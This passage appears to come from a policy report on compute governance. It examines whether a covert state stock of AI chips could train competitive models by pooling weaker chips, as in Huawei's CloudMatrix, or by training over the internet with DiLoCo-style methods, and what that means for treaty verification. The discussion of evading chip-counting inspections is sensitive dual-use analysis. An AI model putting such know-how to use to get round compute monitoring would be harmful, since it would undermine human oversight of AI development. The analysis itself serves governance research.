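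Better methods have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability through inference falls five- to tenfold each year. Some of that drop comes from newer chips, which a hidden stock would not get, but much of it comes from models that use fewer tokens to reach an answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

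A covert project would benefit from such savings only if somebody kept publishing better models or its own researchers could improve the ones it had. Under AI 2040's Plan A, companies would publish their methods, while MIRI's draft would ban most of the research behind them. If MIRI's ban worked, the project would have only the best weights published before the agreement, and its 12,500 copies would not improve unless it used some of its chips to train them.

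## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: using more chips to make up for weaker ones

A project can try to train a better model on old chips by linking more of them to make up for their slowness. Huawei has tried this in public, because export rules bar Chinese companies from Nvidia's best chips. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman (Xu, 2025) said he expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and presented very large groups of linked chips as the company's answer.

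CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei launched in March 2025, links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes its design. Twelve racks hold the chips, and four more hold only switches. Chips in different servers exchange data less than 3% slower than chips in the same server, with less than a microsecond of extra delay.

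The CloudMatrix 384's closest Nvidia rival at the time was the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The table uses SemiAnalysis's comparison of the two, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Link speeds are for one direction.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
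| 16-bit operations per chip, trillions per second | 780 | 2,500 | 0.3 |
| 16-bit operations in total, quadrillions per second | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory per chip, gigabytes | 128 | 192 | 0.7 |
| Total memory, terabytes | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip, terabytes per second | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Power of the whole system, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
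| Watts per trillion 16-bit operations per second | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Huawei's chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's machine has five times as many chips and is 1.7 times as fast overall. It uses 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. The ratio is lower for reading memory (1.8 times) and for holding data in memory (1.1 times), so weaker chips use less extra electricity in inference than in training. SemiAnalysis's original article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gave slightly worse ratios, with 4.1 times the power in total and 2.5 times per operation.

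Patel and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in China, which is short of chips but not of electricity. They say the generating capacity China has added since 2011 equals that of the entire American grid. Tom's Hardware puts the price of electricity in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity to run a CloudMatrix at full power for a year would cost about $274,000.

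The machine also does well on real work. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 on 256 of the 384 chips. Of these, 96 processed users' prompts and the other 160 generated the answers, at 1,943 tokens per second each. Published tests on Nvidia hardware reached 2,172 on the H100 and 2,325 on the H800, though with larger batches of users. The 910C came within about 10% of the H100 despite having about 80% of its arithmetic speed. Huawei measured the 910C's performance itself, on software its engineers had tuned for this model.

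### Successors up to late 2026

Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C machines by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has all 384 chips, together they can perform as many operations as about 300,000 H100s and need about 560 megawatts.

Xu announced two larger successors in 2025. The Atlas 950 was to link up to 8,192 newer chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres, and the Atlas 960 up to 15,488 in 220 cabinets. Machines built on the 950 chips were in commercial use by September 2026. The 960 machine that Huawei presented that month has only 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the planned maximum. Each 960 chip is about twice as fast as a 950, so this machine needs only half as many chips to match the full Atlas 950's 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second.

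Huawei also plans to join many of these machines into a "SuperCluster". According to The Decoder's *Huawei doubles down on scale*, it would have more than 524,000 Ascend 950 chips, perform 524 quintillion 8-bit operations per second and occupy about 64,000 square metres. By the usual conversion, its computing power would equal only about 265,000 H100e.

### What pooling costs

In each step of pretraining, every chip computes its share, sends its results to others and waits for theirs before the next step begins:

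time per step = operations per step / (number of chips × speed of each chip) + time spent exchanging results

Adding chips shortens only the time spent computing, not the time spent exchanging data. Suppose a step takes 0.9 seconds of computing and 0.1 seconds of exchange. With four times as many chips, the computing takes 0.225 seconds. If the exchange still takes 0.1 seconds, the step takes 0.325 seconds. The run is then only 3.1 times as fast, and the exchange takes up 31% of the time instead of 10%.

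The exchange can also slow down as the group grows. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold the parts of the model it needs. Zuo and colleagues timed this on groups of dies, the pieces of silicon inside Huawei's chips, each of which has two. Sending the tokens out took 116 microseconds among 8 dies and 152 among 256, and each die's data rate fell by 24%. They call this a scalability bottleneck. DeepSeek's H800s, which use a slower network between servers, took 163 microseconds in the smaller group and 194 in the larger.

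Engineers can reduce the time chips spend waiting by having them compute on one batch while they exchange data for another. On CloudMatrix, this raised output by 6–9% when R1 was generating text and by 23–31% when it was reading prompts. In pretraining, developers can also give each chip more data per step so it exchanges results less often, but beyond a certain point the extra data hardly speeds up learning.

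Using more chips takes more power, cooling and floor space, and the links between them add to all three. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the fibres between chips. Xu explains that copper cables can join two cabinets at most, while ordinary optical links reach further but fail more often. Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022, but Patel and colleagues say the company dropped the plan because the optical modules and extra switches made the machine too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei says the optical system in its new Ascend 960 machine replaces 40,000 conventional modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts. An entire CloudMatrix draws about that much power.

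More parts also mean more failures, and so more restarts from the last saved copy. Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving seldom loses more work with each fault. A standard approximation gives the best compromise:

time between saves = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

share of time lost = √(2 × time to save / time between failures)

Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s, stopped about once every three hours. If each save paused the chips for a minute, saving every 19 minutes would minimize the lost time, at about 10% of the run plus the time for restarts. With four times as many chips of the same reliability, a fault would occur every 46 minutes and the loss would roughly double, to about 21%. Developers can reduce the loss by saving in the background, or by letting the run continue without the chips that failed.

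### Matching a site of 400,000 Blackwells

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example of a frontier cluster because it uses a single generation of chips. Epoch AI puts it at 1.019 million H100e in late November 2026, second to Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports 50,000 Blackwells in each building, so the total is equivalent to about 400,000 chips in eight buildings. Together they can perform about 10^21 16-bit operations per second.

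The number of older chips that would match this speed is:

chips needed = total speed of the site / speed of one older chip

An A100 performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so the answer is 3.2 million A100s. Pilz and colleagues estimate power by multiplying the chips' maximum power by 2.03 to account for the rest of the servers and the network. This gives 812 watts per A100, consistent with IFP's figure of 6.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip server. The table uses the same method for the H100. For the 910C, it uses SemiAnalysis's figure for a whole CloudMatrix. None of the power figures includes cooling.

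| Chip | Chips needed | Total memory, petabytes | Power, megawatts | Power compared with Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (Abilene itself) | 400,000 | 77 | 824 | 1 |
| H100 | 1.02 million | 82 | 1,450 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C, in 3,360 CloudMatrix machines | 1.29 million | 165 | 1,880 | 2.3 |
| A100 | 3.23 million | 258 | 2,620 | 3.2 |

Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene is probably sound, since 400,000 Blackwells in Nvidia's 72-chip racks would draw about 810 megawatts by SemiAnalysis's figure. Cooling and other building equipment add 20–50%, so the A100s would need between 3.1 and 3.9 gigawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The A100s' 3.2-fold disadvantage is slightly smaller than the yearly efficiency trend would predict for chips four and a half years apart.

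For a covert project, the extra power, cooling and floor space mean a larger and more noticeable site.

The match in the table also leaves out chip failures. If every chip failed as often as Meta's H100s did, a single run on all 3.2 million A100s would meet a fault about once a minute, while one on 400,000 Blackwells would meet one every seven or eight minutes. Neither run could stop for every fault, but the A100 run would have to work around eight times as many. Epoch AI notes that a data centre may divide its chips among many jobs, so OpenAI may never use all of Abilene for one run, and the A100s are much better suited to smaller jobs.

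### Where the pooled chips fall short

No known hidden stock is close to three million A100s. The 100,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example would match about 40,000 Blackwells, four fifths of the number in one building at Abilene. For a run of fixed size, the total number of operations is what matters, and pooling weaker chips recovers nearly all of it. If communication and restarts took up a third of the time, a 30-day run would take 45 days.

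Many weaker chips can also have a lot of memory in total. Together, the A100s in the table have more than three times Abilene's memory and about twice its memory bandwidth. Counting in H100e would leave out this advantage, as it does with the H20.

Each chip has no more memory than before, so a large model has to be spread over more chips, and its speed for each user then depends on the links between them. At 8 bits per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters would fit on six 910Cs, but Zuo and colleagues spread the copy that generates text over 160 chips to read many parts of the model at once. Even so, tightening the limit from 50 milliseconds per token to 15 cut each chip's output from 1,943 tokens per second to 538.

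Huawei could do this because it had designed a network for it. A hidden stock would more likely consist of ordinary servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek's H800 servers exchange data with one another at 400 gigabits per second per chip, a seventh of the speed of the links inside a CloudMatrix. In the test with R1, returning results among 256 H800s took 360 microseconds, against 149 on Huawei's machine. CloudMatrix is therefore a favourable example for the argument that old chips can stand in for new ones. Ordinary servers would be at less of a disadvantage in pretraining, which mostly does not need such tight links, according to the experts IFP consulted.

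A fixed stock of chips cannot keep up with rivals who are still building, even with better links. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 100,000 hidden H100s would have equalled the largest site in September 2024, but by late November 2026 they would have had about a fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

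## INTELLECT and later runs: training over the internet

Huawei's machine keeps its 384 chips close together on a network built for them. Since 2023 researchers have been working on ways to train one model on chips in separate buildings or countries, linked by ordinary internet connections. If that works well, a state would not need all its chips in one place for pretraining.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their chips with nobody in charge. A hidden stock of chips would be closer to the first case, because one government would control all of it, but most of the public evidence comes from the second.

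### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Chips in an ordinary pretraining run have to combine their results at every step. Each group of chips calculates one change for each weight in its own copy of the model, and the groups average these changes to keep the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips exchanging updates several times a second.

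A data centre can do this because its links are fast. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. Contributors on the internet have hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers, and each message takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to arrive.

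Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out an extreme case, training DeepSeek-V3 over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 updates. At that speed, one update would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

### Training alone, then merging

The usual way around this comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then merge what they have learned:

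site's change = shared weights at the start of the round − site's weights at the end of the round

new shared weights = shared weights at the start of the round − rate × average of all sites' changes

Every site downloads the new shared weights and begins another round. The published method also adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds and produces much better models than plain averaging. With eight sites, DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a widely used dataset while exchanging 500 times less data.

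Later methods also shrink each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters in rounds of 30 steps. From every 4,096 changes, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept the remainder and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes got through eventually. The size of one message is:

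data per round = 72 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

The table compares this with the alternatives for the same model, assuming uncompressed values take 32 bits each. Each step took about 40 seconds of computing.

| What each site sends | Data per step | Upload time per step at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| All changes, at every step | 288 GB | 38 minutes |
| All changes, every 30 steps | 9.6 GB | 77 seconds |
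| Compressed changes, every 30 steps | 0.066 GB | 0.5 seconds |

Each site also had to download the changes from up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes in total each round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They list link speeds of 500 "Mb/s" for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 500 megabits per second the downloads would take ten minutes, so the 70-second average is possible only if the unit is megabytes. The download speed would then be around 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres but rare in homes.

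### The public runs

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. Up to 14 sites, each with eight H100s, trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging data to merge their results. In 2025 the start-up Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, and Pluralis trained one with 7.5 billion on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.

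The table gives the main runs with published token counts. The FLOP figures use the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Sites and chips | Training FLOP | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 33% on MMLU |
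| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Approved contributors | 3 × 10^23 | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites, 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67% on MMLU |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 5 data centres, 48 A100s | 7 × 10^20 | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 | Close to a reference run in one place |

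Covenant-72B is the largest of these by computation and the first with respectable scores. It scores 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on almost twice as much text. It trails Llama 2 by four points on two tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose because the models' data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and a project that wanted a capable model in 2026 would do far better to download one of the published Chinese models than to repeat this run.

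Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. A program tested contributors' changes on samples of text and selected which ones to merge, to keep out useless or malicious work. A government using its own chips would not have the problem of untrusted contributors.

The Orion-100B run had the largest model in the table but used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it a test of whether the system works at that size and says the developers stopped it to save money. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much training anyone can do over the internet.

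Google has used similar methods internally. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation over those links.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It put the internet runs between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies up to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the frontier models. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, still roughly 1,000 times less. The gap to an ordinary frontier model is smaller. If most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan stated, Covenant-72B used at most about 210 times less than those models.

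Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The newer runs do not fit that trend. The largest run grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. If Consilience was nearer the top of Epoch AI's range than the table suggests, there was no growth at all. Both runs from mid-2026 were smaller than Covenant-72B. A handful of runs is thin evidence, and one well-funded project could restore the trend, but among published runs the gap with the frontier has not narrowed since late 2024.

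Epoch AI did not expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. It thought the communication problem was largely solvable. The biggest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much money invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

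The newsletter Import AI (2026) similarly considers it unlikely that decentralised runs will ever use more computation than centralised ones, though they may narrow the gap further.

These forecasts are about volunteers. A state with a hidden stock has already gathered its chips, so the main obstacle Epoch AI identified would not apply to it.

### Slow sites, full memories and more copies

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest before merging. Google's later version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes the wait. A central program merges whatever changes have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

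One test trained a model on eight groups of chips from two generations of Google's TPU, with the slowest groups at least 18% behind the fastest. When every group waited for all the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the program merged each change as soon as it arrived, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Adding a short grace period for latecomers kept the chips fully busy and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0. The model was small, with 2 billion parameters, so the test shows that mixing generations can work, but not how well it would work in a frontier run.

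In tests on a model of a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between contributors and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the merging. Slow connections also caused delays in Orion-100B, where several machines took much longer than the rest to upload their weights, sometimes leaving the others idle.

Memory is a harder limit, because DiLoCo and its close relatives need a full copy of the model at every site. Training takes much more memory than inference. At full precision, each parameter needs about 16 bytes, for the weight, its latest change and two running averages that the training method keeps. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes, enough to train a model of about 40 billion parameters. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need about 17 such servers at each site. Developers can reduce these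 requirements by storing some of the numbers less precisely or moving them to ordinary memory, as Covenant-72B's developers did, but the smallest site's memory still limits the size of the model.

Some developers avoid the limit by splitting the model, so that each chip holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. This means sending data constantly instead of once per round, so they compress it heavily. Orion-100B split each copy of its model across 16 single A100s and cut each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. It ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach side by side. Pluralis-8B used the same approach with seven stages and got 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes another variant, which was used to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate 48-gigabyte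 cards.

The remaining cost is quality. Copies that train apart drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computation. Extended to more sites, this gives a rough rule:

extra computation needed = (number of sites)^0.2

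By this rule, 100 sites need about 2.5 times as much computation as one site for the same result, and 10,000 sites need about six times as much. Nobody has tested the rule at that scale. Google's newer experiments are more encouraging. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Cruz expects little benefit from adding full copies of the model beyond a couple of dozen, but Cruz is also promoting the rival method of splitting the model.

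### Whether counting chips still works

Researchers agree more about the facts than about their implications. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind training in data centres. It concludes that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, internet training limits which models a regulation can reach. Kryś and colleagues worry that powerful models will spread to more people, and that nobody will be able to switch off a network with no owner.

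Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect chips to matter as much as before. They argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing the amount a model needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that volunteers discover. They may have little reason to hurry. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread single runs over many places.

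Baker and colleagues define a large cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control, even if those chips are in many locations. They add that the whole system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat would choose the part least likely to catch it.

Their definition leaves out small collections because checking them would mean intruding on modest computing centres and perhaps people's own computers. None of the public runs comes near the threshold. Covenant-72B used 160 B200s, equal to about 400 H100s. Its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP was about half the maximum that MIRI's draft would allow for any training run, and well inside the range that would need inspectors' approval. A few hundred chips therefore matter wherever they are under an agreement like MIRI's, but much less under one that covers only frontier training.

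### What spreading does for a hidden stock

Dividing 100,000 hidden H100s among several sites adds no computing power and slows training. In one place and at full speed, they could finish Shavit's run in 14.7 days. By the rough rule above, training an equally good model would take them about 22 days across eight sites and 37 days across a hundred. If the hidden chips are 1% of the world's computing power, they can do at most 1% of the world's training, however their owner arranges them.

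The same methods can help owners of declared chips more than owners of hidden ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An owner of many sites can join them to train a much larger model than any one site could, but joining hidden sites can't provide more computing power than the hidden stock's total. If the concern is one state overtaking another, better methods for joining sites therefore favour the side with more chips.

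Training in loosely linked groups would suit an ageing hidden stock, because old chips come in mixed generations and fail more often, and ordinary training handles both badly. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, conventional training that could continue without the failed machines did useful work 58% of the time, while eight loosely linked groups managed 88%. That failure rate is about six times the rate of interruptions per chip in Meta's Llama 3 run. A project with an ageing stock could therefore keep more of its chips in one training run than Llama 3's record would suggest, including older chips that would otherwise slow down the newer ones.

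The evidence for this still comes from small models and simulations. Judging by the published batch sizes and round times, the chips that trained Covenant-72B reached only about a fifth of their peak speed. A stock of 100,000 chips is about 250 times larger than the one used in that run.
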